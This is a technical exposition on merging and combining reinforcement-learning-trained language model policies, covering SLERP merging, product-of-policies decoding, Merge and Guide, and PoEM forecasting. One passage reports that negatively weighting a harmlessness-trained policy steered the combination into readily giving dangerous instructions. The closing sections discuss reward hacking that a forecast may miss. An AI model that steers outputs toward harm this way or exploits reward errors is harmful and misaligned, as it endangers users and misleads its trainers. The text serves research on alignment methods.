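*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes how a developer used merging to build a language model for a company's internal requests. The developer fine-tuned one model on demonstrations and then trained three copies separately with GRPO, each with a reward designed for its domain. One copy learned to follow instructions, another to call software functions, and the third to handle general requests.

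The developer merged the instruction and function experts with SLERP, then merged the result with the general expert. Since the order of merging affects the outcome when SLERP combines three models, the developer tried every order and searched over a grid of coefficients. This is practical with three experts, but the number of combinations grows quickly with each added expert.

Reinforcement learning may have made these experts easier to merge, as it did in Ren and colleagues' tests, but after merging, the model still sometimes made formatting mistakes in its function calls and lost structural markers from its answers. The developer experimented with a short round of fine-tuning on demonstrations to repair these problems. Formatting errors matter more in function calls than in conversation, because one misplaced bracket can make a call fail.

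*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* compares several ways of merging the three experts, which can identify the best merge. Measuring the benefit of merging itself would require comparison with a single policy trained on all three rewards with the same total computation. The report also describes the method as SLERP "of model weights". If this means the full weights rather than the changes from the shared starting point, the WARP experiments suggest the result would nearly match a plain weighted average.

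## Combining policies while they generate text

A developer can combine policies during generation by running them all on the same prompt and combining their probabilities for each next token. Weight averaging, by contrast, merges the policies into one network before generation. Combining probabilities is based on an exact result about optimal policies, and the networks don't need to come from the same initial model or even be the same size.

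### The product of policies

If a policy is optimal for a reward r_i under a KL penalty with coefficient β, then

π_i(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r_i(x, y)/β)

where ∝ means equal up to the factor that makes the probabilities add up to one. Take N such policies with the same reference policy and the same β, and choose weights w₁, …, w_N that add up to one. Raising each policy to the power of its weight and multiplying the results gives

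π₁^w₁ · … · π_N^w_N ∝ π_ref · exp((w₁·r₁ + … + w_N·r_N)/β)

The reference policy appears only once because its exponents add up to one. The right-hand side is the optimal policy for the weighted sum of the rewards. So in theory, the developer can get the result of training on any weighted sum without doing that training.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers: one very helpful but risky, a compromise, and one very safe but unhelpful. The table shows a policy trained for helpfulness combined at equal weights with one trained for harmlessness.

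| | Risky | Compromise | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness policy | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Harmlessness policy | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Product before normalizing | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Product | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| Plain average of probabilities | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.31 |

The first entry of the product is √(0.60 × 0.02), or 0.11. The plain average is the same as choosing one of the two policies by coin toss for each prompt, so it gives an extreme answer 62% of the time. The product favours the compromise because an answer that is very unlikely under either policy stays unlikely.

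The product is right because the compromise has the highest average reward. If the reference policy gives all three answers equal probability, β = 1, and the risky answer's helpfulness reward is set to zero, the helpfulness rewards are 0, −0.46 and −3.40. The harmlessness rewards are the same numbers in reverse order, so the averages are −1.70, −0.46 and −1.70.

Like a weighted sum, the product can favor extreme answers over a balanced one. If the three answers scored (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) on the two rewards, the product would give the balanced answer a probability of only 16% and each extreme answer 42%.

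### From whole answers to tokens

No one can compute the product for every possible answer. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, therefore build the answer one token at a time. Their method, multi-objective decoding, chooses the token s with the highest value of

w₁ · log π₁(s | x, y so far) + … + w_N · log π_N(s | x, y so far)

This amounts to taking a weighted average of the networks' logits, the raw scores that they turn into probabilities. Shi and colleagues prove that the whole answer with the highest product is the most probable under the reference policy among all answers whose weighted reward reaches a certain level. Choosing the best token at each step only approximates that answer, and they acknowledge that this may reduce quality.

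The two versions differ because the policies may agree on the next token and then disagree about what follows. Suppose answers have two tokens, and both policies give A and B a 50% chance of coming first. After A, they make identical predictions. After B, one policy gives the two possible continuations probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, and the other reverses them. A token-by-token product starts with A and B equally often. In the product over whole answers, the two continuations of B each have a factor of √(0.98 × 0.02), or 0.14. They total 0.28, compared with 1 for the continuations of A, so A comes first in 78% of answers. The token-by-token version misses this effect because it normalizes the first token's probabilities without considering later tokens.

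In general, let Z_t be the sum of the combined probabilities over all possible tokens at step t, before normalizing. It equals one where the policies agree and is smaller where they disagree. The two distributions are then related by

π_whole(y) ∝ π_token(y) · Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T

for an answer of T tokens. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, used this relation to measure the difference, reweighting answers from a token-by-token combination of two, four or eight policies. The KL divergence between the two versions was 0.6 to 2.7 nats per answer, but the average reward changed by at most 0.03 standard deviations. The whole-answer product was even slightly further from the policy that reinforcement learning produced. The answers were at most 96 tokens long, however, and with eight policies the reweighting left the equivalent of only 7 to 13 independent samples per prompt.

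### What running several policies costs and gains

Multi-objective decoding keeps every policy in memory and runs each one on every token. Three policies of 7 billion parameters each take about three times the memory and computation of one merged network. If the policies are low-rank adapters on one network, they need far less memory but the same number of passes. All the policies must share a tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens, because otherwise their probabilities would cover different sets of tokens.

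Multi-objective decoding avoids the main hazard of weight averaging, which is that two networks can compute the same thing with different parameters. Shi and colleagues demonstrated this with two small policies trained for relevance and factual accuracy. They reversed the signs of two attention matrices in the last two layers of one network. These matrices affect the output only through their product, so the network's predictions stayed the same, and so did the combined probabilities. Rewarded Soups, which averages weights, had been about as good as multi-objective decoding on the original networks but became noticeably worse after the reversal.

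The larger tests of multi-objective decoding used LLaMA2-7B policies trained with PPO. On Reddit summaries, with one reward for general quality and one for faithfulness, its Pareto front was generally above those of Rewarded Soups and of joint training on weighted sums of the rewards. For an assistant with rewards for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, it beat Rewarded Soups for every pair of rewards, but joint training balanced harmlessness and humour better.

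They also combined all three assistant policies. The table shows the weighted sum of the three rewards for some of the weightings they tried. The last column, calculated from the specialists' separate scores, gives the expected result of picking one specialist at random for each prompt, with the weights as probabilities.

| Weights for helpfulness, harmlessness, humour | Multi-objective decoding | Rewarded Soups | Random specialist |
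|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| 0.33 each | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

Shi and colleagues report that multi-objective decoding scored 12.8% higher than Rewarded Soups at equal weights (0.44 versus 0.39), but it barely beat the random choice at those weights. It did better than Rewarded Soups on seven of the ten weightings and worse on three, all with a helpfulness weight of at least 0.4. The same reward models were used both to train and to evaluate the policies, so the test could not detect reward hacking.

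The weights can also be negative, which creates a safety problem. Shi and colleagues combined a policy trained to give better answers with one trained to give safer answers, using weights of 5 and −4. The harmlessness score fell from −8.26 for the first policy alone to −14.88, and the combination readily gave dangerous instructions. Training a policy to avoid harm therefore gives anyone who can read its token probabilities a way to steer another policy toward harm. Averaging the two policies' parameters with the same weights produced only one repeated word.

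### Merging first, then steering

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Merge and Guide* that multi-objective decoding takes too much memory and depends too heavily on the specialist models' abilities. Their method merges weights twice, so only two networks have to run, however many rewards there are.

The first merge uses the *Bone Soups* method to build a base policy for the user's priorities. If two policies trained on 80/20 and 20/80 mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness, and the user wants 65% and 35%, the coefficients λ₁ and λ₂ have to satisfy

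0.8·λ₁ + 0.2·λ₂ = 0.65

0.2·λ₁ + 0.8·λ₂ = 0.35

so they are 0.75 and 0.25. For priorities of 90% and 10%, they are 1.17 and −0.17, which means that the merged policy lies beyond the first of the trained ones.

The second merge combines value models. A value model estimates, from an unfinished answer, the reward the finished answer will get. Xie and colleagues prepare one for each reward and average their weights according to the user's priorities. At each step, the method multiplies the base policy's probability for each token by a function of the token's value, such as its exponential. If the base policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and their values are 0.2 and 1.0, using the exponential gives products of 0.73 and 1.09, so the second token ranks higher. Because the values estimate the finished answer's reward, they can provide some of the foresight that a token-by-token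 product lacks.

Guidance works only if the base policy already gives suitable tokens a reasonable probability. To show this, Xie and colleagues steered three fixed policies on a summarization task with rewards for faithfulness and summary quality. One policy was trained only on demonstrations, and the other two were each trained on one of the rewards. However strong the guidance, each policy covered only a small part of the trade-off between faithfulness and quality. Merging a new base policy for each set of priorities gave a wider and better range of trade-offs, even without guidance, so the choice of base policy seems to have mattered more than the steering.

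Xie and colleagues report that the full method gives a better Pareto front than existing methods, measured by the rewards themselves, and follows the requested priorities more closely. They also found that value models have linear mode connectivity, and that merging them gives better control than averaging their predictions.

### Forecasting a training run

Hamidieh and colleagues use the product of policies to predict what training on a new reward would produce. Their method, PoEM (product of experts mixing), starts from policies already trained on other rewards:

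1. Sample a few answers to each of several hundred prompts and score them with the new reward.
2. For each answer and each existing policy, compute the log ratio φ_k = log π_k(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x).
3. Subtract each prompt's average from the scores and the log ratios, then use least squares to find the weights α_k with which the log ratios best predict the scores.
4. Generate text token by token from log π_ref + α₁·φ₁ + … + α_n·φ_n.

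The regression makes sense because β·φ_k is the reward for which policy k is exactly optimal, apart from a constant for each prompt. Subtracting the averages removes that constant. The regression therefore expresses the new reward in terms of what the policies learned, even if they learned their original rewards imperfectly. About 100 prompts with four answers each gave nearly the same weights as the full set of 323.

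For some training methods, the combined change also needs to be scaled up. GRPO and direct preference optimization discard the scale of the reward, so a policy trained on a mixture of rewards moves about as far from the reference policy as a specialist does. But the average of several different log ratios is shorter than the originals. With four unrelated log ratios of equal length, the average is half as long. PoEM multiplies the average by a factor that restores the length, much as spherical interpolation does for weights.

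Hamidieh and colleagues first tested rewards that were mixtures of the old ones, using policies built on Qwen3-0.6B. Twenty of the rewards were simple measures of the text, such as vocabulary diversity or readability. They also trained a policy on each new reward. An error of 0 in the table means PoEM matched the gain in reward from this training, and 1 means it was as far off as the reference policy.

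| Existing policies | New rewards | Median error, fitted weights | Median error, true weights | Median error, second training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 text measures, GRPO | 32 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| 20 text measures, direct preference optimization | 32 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Four reward models, PPO | 8 | 0.05 | 0.08 | not tested |
| ArmoRM's helpfulness and safety ratings, PPO | 3 | 0.07 | 0.22 | not tested |

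Policies can differ even when they earn the same reward, so Hamidieh and colleagues also compared token probabilities, using the true weights. For all 43 mixtures with policies trained by GRPO or PPO, PoEM was closer to the trained policy than the reference policy was. With direct preference optimization, this was true for only 13 of 32 mixtures. With the GRPO policies, the specialist whose reward had the most weight earned about as much reward on its own as PoEM did.

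One test of PoEM used mathematics problems and two policies, one trained to give correct answers and the other to give short ones. For three mixtures of these goals, PoEM predicted the accuracy of a policy trained on the mixture to within 1.3 percentage points and its average answer length to within 15 tokens. Using the better of the two original policies as the prediction gave errors of up to 10 points or 88 tokens.

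Forecasting an entirely new reward is harder, but it can still work because policies differ less than their rewards do. Among the 20 GRPO policies, the log ratios varied along about half as many independent directions as the rewards. For ten policies trained on varied public reward models, the log ratios of nine policies explained a median of 88% of the variation in the tenth's, while nine of the rewards explained only 50% of the variation in the tenth reward.

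PoEM computes a coverage score to judge in advance whether a forecast will work. The score is the share of the variation in the new reward that the fitted weights explain on prompts left out of the fit. Hamidieh and colleagues held out each of the 20 GRPO policies in turn. PoEM achieved a median of 55% of the gain from training for the nine rewards with coverage above 0.3, and 22% for the other eleven. The threshold came from an earlier test of the same policies, which may make it look more reliable than it is. Coverage scores also can't be compared between sets of policies. For one set of four, they were close to zero, yet PoEM achieved 56 to 83% of the gain.

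The most practical test used policies trained on five smaller reward models to predict the result of training on an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the same family. PoEM matched the full gain in reward. On 325 of 347 prompts, it was closer to the trained policy than a second training run was. But all six reward models had learned from the same preference data. With policies trained on nine reward models made by other groups, PoEM achieved 60% of the gain, less than the 70% from using the large reward model to pick the best of 16 answers.

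All the language policies were small, with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, and were trained for at most a few hundred steps or a few passes through the data. Longer training may change policies in ways that the existing ones don't cover. Using PoEM permanently would also take a lot of compute, since all the policies have to run at once, although this matters less for a preview.

### When the identity fails

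The product of policies is exact only if each policy is optimal for its own reward, and policies trained with PPO are usually far from optimal. If undertraining leaves one policy's log ratio at half its optimal size, a product with equal weights gives that policy's reward only half as much influence as the other's.

Training the policies with different KL penalties has a similar effect. If the helpfulness policy is trained with β = 0.05 and the harmlessness policy with β = 0.1, an equally weighted product has the exponent 10·r₁ + 5·r₂, so the helpfulness reward gets twice the weight of the harmlessness reward. Fitting the weights to the log ratios, as PoEM does, can correct both problems when the distortion is uniform.

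Shi and colleagues bound the loss from imperfect policies. If each policy's log probability for every answer is off by at most L, the KL divergence of the product from the ideal combination is at most 2·e^C·L, where C is a limit on how far the policies are from the reference policy. The factor e^C is unnecessary for positive weights, because the weighted log probability and the logarithm of the normalizing constant are each off by at most L, so the total error is at most 2L. Even this bound is loose for long texts. An error of 0.01 per token adds up to L = 2 over 200 tokens, which allows a divergence of 4 nats.

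They stopped preference training early to test undertrained policies. With the usual KL penalty, the product averaged 59.5 on five measures of quality, compared with 59.0 for the best specialist and 57.8 for Rewarded Soups. The best specialist beat the product under two of the three other penalties they tried.

If the policies have different reference policies, the product is still optimal for the weighted sum, but relative to a product of those references, which may not be a policy anyone would choose to start from. Shi and colleagues combined a programming model with 7 billion parameters and two general models with 13 billion. With 75% of the weight on the programming model, the combination solved 45.1% of programming problems, compared with 41.7% for that model alone. With equal weights, it solved 22.0%, fewer than any of the three models alone. The theory for a shared reference policy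 does not explain either result.

The identity also applies to errors in the rewards. If each reward contains an error b_i, the product is optimal for the weighted sum of the true rewards plus w₁·b₁ + … + w_N·b_N. When all the policies were trained on reward models for the same objective, a product with equal weights is equivalent to training on the ensemble's mean score, so errors that the reward models share remain. An error in only one model can also remain, though averaging reduces it. If one of two models overrates an answer by two units, the equally weighted product favours that answer as much as a policy trained on a single model that overrates it by one.

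Errors in the new reward can also mislead PoEM. Hamidieh and colleagues warn that PoEM's coverage score may miss a rare answer that exploits the reward. Suppose the reward overrates one answer in 10,000 by 1.5 units and β is 0.1. The optimal policy multiplies the relative probability of such answers by e^15, about 3.3 million, and generates them more than 99% of the time. A sample of 1,300 answers has only a 12% chance of containing one, so the forecast could look accurate even though actual training might produce reward hacking.
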